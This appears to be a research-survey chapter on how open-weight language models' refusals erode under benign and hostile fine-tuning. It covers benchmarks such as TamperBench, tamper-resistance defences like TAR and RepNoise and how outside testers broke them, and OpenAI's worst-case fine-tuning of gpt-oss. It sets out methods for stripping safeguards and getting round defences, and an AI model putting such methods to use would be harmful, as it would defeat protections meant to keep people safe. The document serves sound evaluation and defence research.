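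Developers have put much more work into safety training since GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, but it hasn't made refusals durable. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports harmfulness scores close to 100% after hostile fine-tuning of DeepSeek-R1 and two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to a current model

The effect of fine-tuning on harmless data matters to far more users than deliberate attacks do. The largest study of this effect is Cao, Lyu and colleagues' *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). They used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight assistants with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of these versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

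Whether fine-tuning weakened refusals depended mostly on the kind of data. The researchers used three datasets of general instructions and answers, one of them about programming, and two datasets of narrow tasks, school maths problems and medical exam questions. In the main group of experiments, the instruction datasets weakened refusals in 54 of 63 versions, compared with 3 of 42 for the narrow tasks. Those three were all versions of a single model trained on the maths problems. In the worst case, a version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, although the original had already complied with 24.3%.

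The results also varied by chance, differing by as much as 26 points when the researchers repeated each combination of model and data three times with different random starting conditions. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service therefore has to test each new version, even if the model's refusals survived last time.

Cao and colleagues also asked whether the fine-tuned models had lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they trained a probe to separate the two kinds of request. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that takes as input the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They then applied each probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions of that model. They measured separation as the difference between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores.

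In all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests, the probe separated the two kinds of request about as well as before at the last token of the request. But at the last token before the reply begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in versions whose refusals had held. Models whose compliance had risen more had also lost more separation at that point.

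So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but this distinction had less influence on how they began to answer. That fits the idea that refusals depend on the start of the reply, though a probe shows only what information researchers can read out of a model, not whether the model uses it. If the distinction is intact, honest users may only need to reconnect it to the reply to restore refusals after fine-tuning, which should be easier than teaching it again.

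### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

Until recently, it was hard to compare how well open-weight models resist tampering, because each research group chose its own attacks and measures of harm. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Some were pretrained base models and others had been trained as assistants. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences against attack.

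Two of the nine kinds of tampering fine-tuned the model on harmless text, as an innocent user might. Six used harmful training data, which was translated into French in one of them and combined with a jailbreak in three. The ninth left the weights alone and disturbed the model's internal representations while it was running. For the other eight, software tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, as a persistent attacker might.

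The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automated grader that scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether it refuses and how specific and convincing it is. They measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They counted a tampered model only if it kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 45% had to stay above about 40%.

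This condition excludes models that comply but have become useless. When the researchers dropped it and looked only for the highest harm score, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

With the condition in place, all 21 models still had worst-case harm scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging kind of tampering, one of the three that combined harmful data with a jailbreak, produced an average harm score of 0.84 across all models. The other five kinds of hostile fine-tuning produced averages between 0.76 and 0.82. Disturbing the internal representations affected the larger models comparatively little. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harm scores, with little loss of ability.

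Among the undefended models, the Qwen3 assistants did slightly better than their base versions. Under hostile tampering, the Qwen3-4B assistant averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base model, and its worst case was 0.85, compared with 0.89. It refused 15% of requests, while the base model refused 9%, and its harmful answers were a little less specific and convincing. In the Llama family, however, the assistants gave more harmful answers after tampering than the base models did. At 8 billion parameters, the two Llama versions refused equally rarely, but the assistant followed instructions better, including harmful ones.

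A small model's low score can reflect poor answers rather than resistance. The base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters also averaged 0.76, but it refused about as rarely as the 8-billion-parameter version and scored low because its answers were worse.

The added defences made little difference. The best result came from a version trained with TAR, which simulates attacks during training. Its worst case was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it refused 38% of harmful requests after hostile tampering, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before any tampering, the TAR version scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, where the undefended model scored about 45% and guessing would score about 10%. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader raised the score to 24%.

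Another defended version, trained with a method called CRL, held up better under harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35. Under hostile tampering, it averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended model. The other three refused about as rarely as the undefended model did.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models. Four left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended score on both assistants tested. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and hostile tampering still produced average harm scores of at least 0.70. The rebuilt version of TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

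Some of these defences were not designed for such strong attacks, so the researchers adjusted two of them and tested them against a much weaker attack, with little harmful data and a short training run. One defence then cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the same two defences left every harm score at 0.82 or higher. They may be useful against accidents and half-hearted attackers, but they would do little to stop a determined one.

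TamperBench is limited evidence about frontier models, because Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as the largest of the 21 models it tested. Still, a few extra runs on bigger models showed no sign that size helps. After one kind of hostile fine-tuning, the larger models scored worse, with 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct against 0.83 for the 8-billion version, and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The scores also depend on the grader. A second automated grader mostly ranked models the same way, but it gave lower scores overall and made TAR look better, with an average of 0.41 against 0.76 for the undefended model. The benchmark measures refusals, so it doesn't contradict the better results for models that never learned the dangerous material.

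### Losing refusals, losing ability and gaining ability

When people say that someone has "broken" a model's safeguards, they may have any of three outcomes in mind. Each requires its own measurement.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals lost | Share of harmful requests the model complies with | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 0% to at least 98% under jailbreaks |
| General ability lost | Ordinary test scores before and after | Qwen3-8B, from 59% to 18% in the extreme case |
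| Dangerous ability gained | Success at harmful tasks that the model could not do before, even when willing | A filtered model that someone has taught the missing biology |

A model can lose its refusals with or without losing ability. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by training or instructing models to refuse harmless maths and biology questions, whose answers are easy to check. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model. They define the jailbreak tax as (*B* − *J*)/*B*, where *B* is the original accuracy and *J* is the accuracy of the jailbroken replies that don't refuse. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 40% when jailbroken, the tax is one half. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while others that got past the refusals just as reliably cut accuracy in maths by as much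 as 92%.

Removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything about weapons. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), also of FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters before and after removing their safeguards. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the altered versions complied with as many as 95%. Scores on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues also used, hardly changed. With or without safeguards, they ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

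Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the test score by the compliance rate to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. A model that scores 85% on the test and complies with 4% of dangerous requests gets 0.03. If the same model complies with 95%, it gets 0.81, although its knowledge hasn't changed. On this measure, safeguards make a bigger difference in larger models, because those models contain more dangerous knowledge.

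The product is a rough guide at best. A model that complies with every request and answers a four-option test at random would score 0.25. The smallest Llama's 55% is also less impressive than it looks, since always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. As Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, a model that can answer harmless exam questions may still do worse on dangerous ones.

### Is a compliant model a dangerous one?

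Defenders of open weights reasonably reply that a model willing to help with an attack may not be much good at it. Kimi K3's results support this argument. In the joint British and American test that NIST published, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. But it achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, in 0 of 41 tasks. The best models averaged 20 out of 41 with their outer safeguards switched off. Refusals by K3 would have added little protection on those tasks, because it lacked the skill to succeed at them.

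The same test also shows the limits of the reply. On the simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A model that fails at the hardest tasks may still be able to break into a small, badly defended company.

Jailbreaks can make a model less useful, which some people hope will limit misuse, but this effect shrinks as models improve. The most damaging jailbreaks in the experiments by Nikolić and colleagues made a model's answers too confused to be useful. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 jailbreaks reduced the performance of Claude Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, but that of the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%. People who fine-tune a downloaded model don't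 need a jailbreak, and TamperBench shows that they can usually make it compliant while keeping at least 90% of its general test score.

The reply is therefore strongest for weak models, and it must be based on measurements of a model's skill in each dangerous field. Testers can measure that skill only if they remove the refusals before release. The reply also goes out of date quickly, because open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only a few months, according to UK AISI.

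## Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary safety training is not designed to withstand later fine-tuning, and a few steps can undo it. Since 2023, researchers have developed training methods meant to make such fine-tuning fail. These defences often hold against the attacks their developers tried, but outside testers have usually defeated them by slightly changing those attacks or training for longer.

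### What the training should achieve

A tamper-resistant model has to meet three conditions. After a limited amount of hostile training, it should still lack the harmful behaviour. It should be about as useful as an undefended model. Honest users should also still be able to fine-tune it. Meeting all three conditions is hard, although a developer could easily meet the first alone by overwriting the weights with random numbers.

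The hostile training must have a limit, because someone with unlimited resources could train their own model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them freely, for example for 500 steps, but who won't use a significant fraction of the computation that pretraining took. They don't address jailbreaks.

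### Rehearsing the attack

Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), has the developer simulate attacks on the model before release. The bookseller's staff would copy their model, train the copy to name murderers, and measure how well it learns to do so. They would then adjust the original so that the same training works less well on it, and repeat the process hundreds of times.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Meta's open-weight assistant Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly to keep it from regaining knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking. They first applied an ordinary safeguard, which trained the model to turn dangerous text into random noise in its internal representations (the numbers a model computes as it reads).

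The main phase has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the software simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, usually on dangerous text. In the outer loop, it measures how much the attack has achieved at several points, calculates what change to the weights would have made the attack achieve less, and applies that change to the model as it was before the attack. It then starts again with a new attack. The researchers ran 750 of these rounds for each subject.

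Written as a formula, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ · E[*L*₁(*A*(*θ*); *D*₁)] + *λ*₂ · *L*₂(*θ*; *D*₂)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | The weights the developer will release |
| *A*(*θ*) | The weights after a simulated attack *A* |
| E | The average over attacks drawn at random from a chosen set |
| *D*₁, *D*₂ | Dangerous text and ordinary text |
| *L*₁ | The tamper-resistance loss, which is low if the attack has failed |
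| *L*₂ | The retain loss, which is low if the model has kept its general ability |
| *λ*₁, *λ*₂ | The weight given to each aim (4 and 1 for biology and hacking, 3 and 1 for chemistry) |

The retain loss is the sum of two terms, averaged over ordinary texts *x*. The first is the model's error in predicting *x*. The second, ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖², penalises the model for processing ordinary text differently than it did before the main phase began. Here *h*(*x*) is the model's internal representations of *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) is those representations before the main phase.

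For *L*₁, the researchers got better results from rewarding high entropy than from rewarding high prediction error in the attacker's model. High entropy means that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible tokens when it reads dangerous text. When they rewarded prediction error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so the attack still worked. When they used TAR to protect refusals instead of restricting knowledge, *L*₁ rewarded the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

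TAR also uses a shortcut in the outer loop, because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take far too much memory. It calculates which change would improve the attacked weights and makes the same change to the original weights.

### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the finished models with 24 to 26 attacks per subject, each running for 500 steps by default. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, on which random guessing scores 25%, and general knowledge with questions on other subjects.

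| | Biology | Chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge, undefended model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| With TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| With TAR, average after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| With four other defences, average after attacks | 61.3–66.0% | 44.3–47.5% | 41.3–42.2% |
| General knowledge, undefended model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

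On these figures, TAR did far better than the alternatives, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. TamperBench later found a larger drop in a TAR model. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five kinds of attack, 63.9% of harmful test requests succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the undefended model.

Honest fine-tuning still worked in one test. Training the biology-restricted model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score for dangerous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that if an honest user's data contains restricted material, the resulting model may perform poorly at everything. A drug company's data could easily contain such material.

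TAR's resistance to tampering depended heavily on which attacks were used in training. An early version failed against one kind of attack, after which dangerous biology scores averaged 58.7%. When the researchers added a short version of that attack to training, the average fell to 29.7%. This is encouraging for developers who can anticipate an attack, but it also suggests that protection against attacks left out of training may be poor.

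### Other ways to make retraining fail

RepNoise, a defence from the same year, pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise at every layer, so that an attacker's training has little to build on. Its developers admit in *Representation Noising* (2024) that the results depend heavily on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. With one seed the defence withstood three passes over the harmful data, but with another it failed within one pass under otherwise similar settings.

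Self-destructing models lose general ability when someone retrains them for harm. SEAM trains a model so that getting better at harmful answers makes it worse at ordinary tasks. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to answer everything with an error message. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this habit will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

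A third approach reshapes the weights so that training is slow. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps towards values that give a lower loss, meaning a lower error on the training text. If the loss curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others, steps small enough to be stable in the sharp directions make little progress in the rest. The condition number *κ* measures this imbalance, as the largest curvature divided by the smallest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, a classical result says that

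‖*θ*ₜ − *θ*\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/*κ*)ᵗ · ‖*θ*₀ − *θ*\*‖²

where *θ*₀ is the attacker's starting point, *θ*ₜ the weights after *t* steps, and *θ*\* the weights with the lowest loss. If *κ* is 100, the right-hand side falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps. If *κ* is 10,000, it is still at 99%.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out a gap in this argument. The formula gives only an upper limit on the distance left to cover, and an attacker may have much less left than that. The paper's method, BECON, therefore raises *κ* and also flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, so that the first steps of an attack gain little. In a test where a fifth of a customer's fine-tuning data was harmful, raising *κ* alone cut the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 20.1%. Flattening alone cut it to 10.4%, and the two together cut it to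 3.7%.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a more drastic version called SpecDef. It rescales a few of the model's layers and adds others that cancel the effect, so the model answers as before but ordinary fine-tuning soon wrecks the model. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds. SpecDef fails the third condition because it also blocks legitimate fine-tuning.

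Rosati and colleagues proved that an expert who understands this kind of defence can undo it, and that the extra computing resources needed grow far more slowly than the strength of the defence. On a small model, undoing a very strong version took about six times the memory and nearly three times as long per step. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down, and the researchers conclude that such methods can't provide security against well-resourced attackers.

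### When outsiders repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), researchers at Princeton and Google, made the first thorough check of these defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They again attacked the TAR and RepNoise models that the developers had published, mostly within the limits the developers had set.

Simply repeating the attacks was enough to break both RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's developers had presented the training data in the same order every time, so repeating their test gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step), the most successful run left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. They also reran three attacks on TAR's biology model, five times each. TAR's developers had reported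 that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP score to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest score for each attack exceeded 60%.

Attacks also became more reliable when the researchers used a popular training program instead of the developers' own, or made small changes to the settings. They suspect TAR worked largely by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, which an attacker can avoid.

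The defences may not have removed the restricted knowledge from the models, because fine-tuning on material that contained none of it still brought much of it back. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. Such fine-tuning could not restore knowledge that was really gone, and it did not do so in *Deep Ignorance*. The first TAR model also scored at chance on multiple-choice questions when it had to pick a letter, but above 45% when the researchers asked the same questions in chat form and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

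After the criticism, Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, found that the text they had treated as ordinary contained a lot of dangerous material, and that a software bug had made the test attacks present data in orders already used in training. They corrected both problems and retrained their models. They had originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. In the revised paper, which is the source of the figures in the table above, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, with results that vary more from run to run after about 500.

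In later tests, even fewer fine-tuning steps were enough to undo the defenses. Rosati and colleagues measured how many steps it took to bring various models above 60% on WMDP's biology questions, at five learning rates. At the highest rate, an undefended Llama 3.1 took 10 steps, a model defended with RepNoise took 33, and one defended with TAR took 66. The data-filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* lasted longest, at 126 steps, but it had withstood 10,000 in its developers' test under different conditions. At the lowest rate, the TAR model did not exceed 60% in any of the 510 steps, but attackers can choose the learning rate.

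### Why the protection wears off

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that those failures reflect a general weakness, not just faults in two early methods. It compares fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and finds that each assumes a limited attacker. Some keep the model safe under changes to its weights or representations up to a certain size. Some scramble the representations that exist at the time of release. Others train the model against a short simulated attack, or train it so that harmful skill is linked to general ability. Nothing maintains these protections after release, so an attacker who keeps training eventually goes beyond the weight changes or the number of steps that the developer prepared for.

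The developer can't solve this by simulating longer attacks during training, because the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the finished model. In TAR, simulating longer attacks delayed the failure but increased the compute needed to build the defence.

To test the idea, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They deliberately used a simple attack that made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, in 3,375 steps, and never adapted to the defence. They ran it at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. At 21 points in each run, they used StrongREJECT to score the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and tested its general ability with 600 ordinary questions.

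All 72 models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. The average increase was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs the rise came during the first pass through the data, as it did without a defence. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

Some attacks still failed to produce a model that was both harmful and capable. A defence called VAA kept Zephyr's harm score below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model scored only 0.425 for general ability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the original. Qwen3 with VAA ended with a harm score of 0.241, but by then its general ability had fallen from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly what guessing would give. In other cases, the attack increased harm with little or no loss of general ability. The harm score of Llama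 2 with a defence called Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its general ability improved.

The study tested each combination only once, took all its harmful data from one collection, and did not include TAR or RepNoise among its six defences. It also can't show whether VAA would have protected Zephyr against a longer attack. But the result is hard to attribute to an unusually clever attacker, since the attacker just continued an ordinary attack.

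BECON, published in November 2026, shows the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama 2 on harmful data alone and recorded the share of harmful answers.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

The three defences are within four points of each other by the last row, although the first row alone suggests that BECON nearly solves the problem. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. It also moderately reduces the model's ability, with scores falling by about four points on two of four general tests, barely changing on a third and rising on the fourth.

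Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers could get past TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning. They proposed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) as a partial remedy.

### The cost to each side

Slowing an attacker down is worthwhile if the delay is expensive, and so far it isn't. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the model's original training. At the same cost per token, the original training would have cost around $360,000.

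The cost of an attack rises with the size of the model. Kimi K3 uses about 15 times as many parameters per token as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so the same attack would need about 15 times the computation and cost about $3,000 at the same rate. The true cost could be much higher, because so large a model needs many more GPUs just to hold it. The estimate also assumes that the attack would take the same number of steps, which nobody knows. According to the Forum post, there had been no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size. These defences could become more valuable at the frontier if attacks on larger models need many more steps, or useless there if they need fewer.

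A defender has to simulate many more steps of attack than the model learns to resist. TAR used 750 rounds of 64 simulated steps, or 48,000 in total, on eight GPUs, and the resulting model resisted about 500 real steps fairly consistently. An attacker needs skill and suitable data as well as money, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier the data is.

Qi et al. and Rosati et al. both see value in the more modest aim of keeping honest users from removing refusals by accident. Developers would have to test for this separately, because 100 harmless examples were enough to undo much of RepNoise's effect.

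### Judging a claim of resistance

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe a defence the way manufacturers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and nobody takes it to mean that the safe is unbreakable. "Our model is tamper-resistant" specifies none of these. Anyone deciding how much to rely on such a claim should ask for the following:

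- The budget at which the defence fails, in steps, examples and dollars. If it survived every test, the tests should have continued until the attack cost more than a plausible attacker would spend.
- Results from the whole run, because a defence can look excellent after five passes and useless after fifty. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and condenses the results into a "tamper resistance integral". The single number is handy for ranking models, but the full curve also shows when protection gives way.
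- An undefended copy of the same model, attacked in the same way, to show how much the defence adds.
- Attacks that differ in kind. Twenty of the 28 attacks in TAR's original biology tests were the same type of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. A good set includes harmless data, several learning rates, standard training software, and attacks that involve no fine-tuning.
- At least five runs of each attack with different random seeds, and the worst result as well as the average. An attacker can run the attack again and keep the best copy.
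- General ability before and after each attack, along with evidence that honest users can still fine-tune the model, including on subjects close to the restricted one.
- More than one way of asking the questions, since a model that fails a multiple-choice test may still give the answer in conversation.
- Tests on the model the developer will actually release. Results from 8 billion parameters may not carry over to a trillion.
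- Independent testers who have the weights, choose their own attacks and can publish what they find. TAR's developers tried 28 attacks and still missed problems that outsiders found by running some of the same ones again.

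## Testing the model with its refusals removed

Because anyone can train the refusals out of a downloaded model, a developer needs to know before release what the model can do without them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note that developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. That figure describes only the version the developer published. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, instead fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as a capable attacker might after its release. They call this malicious fine-tuning, though worst-case fine-tuning is a more general name, since the people doing it are testers.

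### Why the refusal rate misleads

One of OpenAI's tests required long written answers about how to create a biological threat. Human experts scored about 20%. The version of gpt-oss-120b meant for release scored 0% because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure what it knew. After the researchers trained it to comply and gave it more practice in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

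Refusal rates on plain requests barely separate one model from another. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists StrongREJECT scores for nine open and closed models, all between 98.0% and 99.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 98.6%, the same as Inkling, although FAR.AI's jailbreaks made V4-Pro comply almost every time. On FORTRESS, which uses adversarial prompts, the same nine models range from 36.0% for V4-Pro to 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. The FORTRESS scores are useful to a company that will host the model unaltered, but an attacker with the weights can remove the behaviour that both tests measure.

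### The steps of a worst-case test

OpenAI's procedure has five steps, and the order matters.

1. Make a compliant variant. Testers train a copy of the model until it almost never refuses, then check that it is still as capable as before. OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, held up.
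2. Train that variant further in the dangerous field, using data that an attacker could collect. This brings out skills the model has but uses badly, and may add new ones.
3. Give it the tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser or a command line, and train it to use them.
4. Measure it on tasks that were not in the training data, with scores from human experts for comparison. If the model can browse, block websites that contain the answers.
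5. Run the same tests on the best closed models and on the open-weight models people can already download.

A tester who skips the first step can't tell whether the model refused a task or lacked the skill to do it. Without the second step, the test shows only what an attacker could do with little effort. The last step estimates marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools.

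In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases. They argue that ordinary tests of a model's answers give only a lower bound on how badly it could behave. They also want testers to try other changes that people make to downloaded models, such as compressing them or merging them with other models, and want auditors to have full access to the weights.

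### gpt-oss: an attacker with a million dollars

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch. The budget is generous for a model of this size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training at 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

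For biology, the researchers continued training gpt-oss with access to a web browser. They used public and in-house question sets, as well as laboratory procedures in which the model had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. They added the error-finding exercises because early experiments showed that the model trailed human experts most on this task.

| Test | What it asks for | Human experts | gpt-oss-120b after fine-tuning |
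|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice answers that usually take hands-on experience | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | The error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median) | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | The error in a procedure that is not online | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts |

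The model could write well about dangerous biology but was worse than a specialist at working out why an experiment had failed. It scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA and indistinguishable from all three on the long-form questions. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss was also clearly ahead. The researchers didn't fine-tune the other three models or give them the same tools, so those models could probably have scored higher. The comparison therefore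 overstates how much gpt-oss added to the risk, which is a safer error for a developer than understating it.

The study also bears on data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. When the researchers trained both to comply, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the dangerous text apparently leaves enough for a model to learn from. *Deep Ignorance* got a much stronger effect by removing nearly everything its filter caught.

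### gpt-oss: little gain in hacking

For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a competitor breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Training raised the model's score on these by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it scored three percentage points below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

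Most of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and adding a browser, and neither helped here. The original model never refused these tasks. The fine-tuned one didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. It failed mostly for mundane reasons, such as waiting too long on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers also tried training it on another model's successful solutions and letting it choose among several next moves. Neither raised the score by more than four points.

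An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated attempts with the formula

success after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* allows for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If *α* is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones, so a model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, rather than 99.4%. From the model's actual results, the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many failures would probably give an intruder away on a live network. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine could fail 366 times without anyone noticing.

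OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues say the release might add a small amount to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. They say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

### What the outside reviewers could check

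OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: METR, which evaluates frontier models; SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biotechnology risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft, details of the training data and an hour-long Q&A with OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

SecureBio also ran its own biology tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average across four of them, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

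METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and has published its own account of the review. OpenAI wanted only suggestions for improving the tests or adding new ones that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though it did remove a reference to how the published paper differed from the draft.

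The review improved the study. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A judgement that a model was below High could therefore depend heavily on it. OpenAI corrected faults that had inflated scores on ProtocolQA, ran every model again and added the exercises with deliberate errors to the training data. It also built TroubleshootingBench as a second check.

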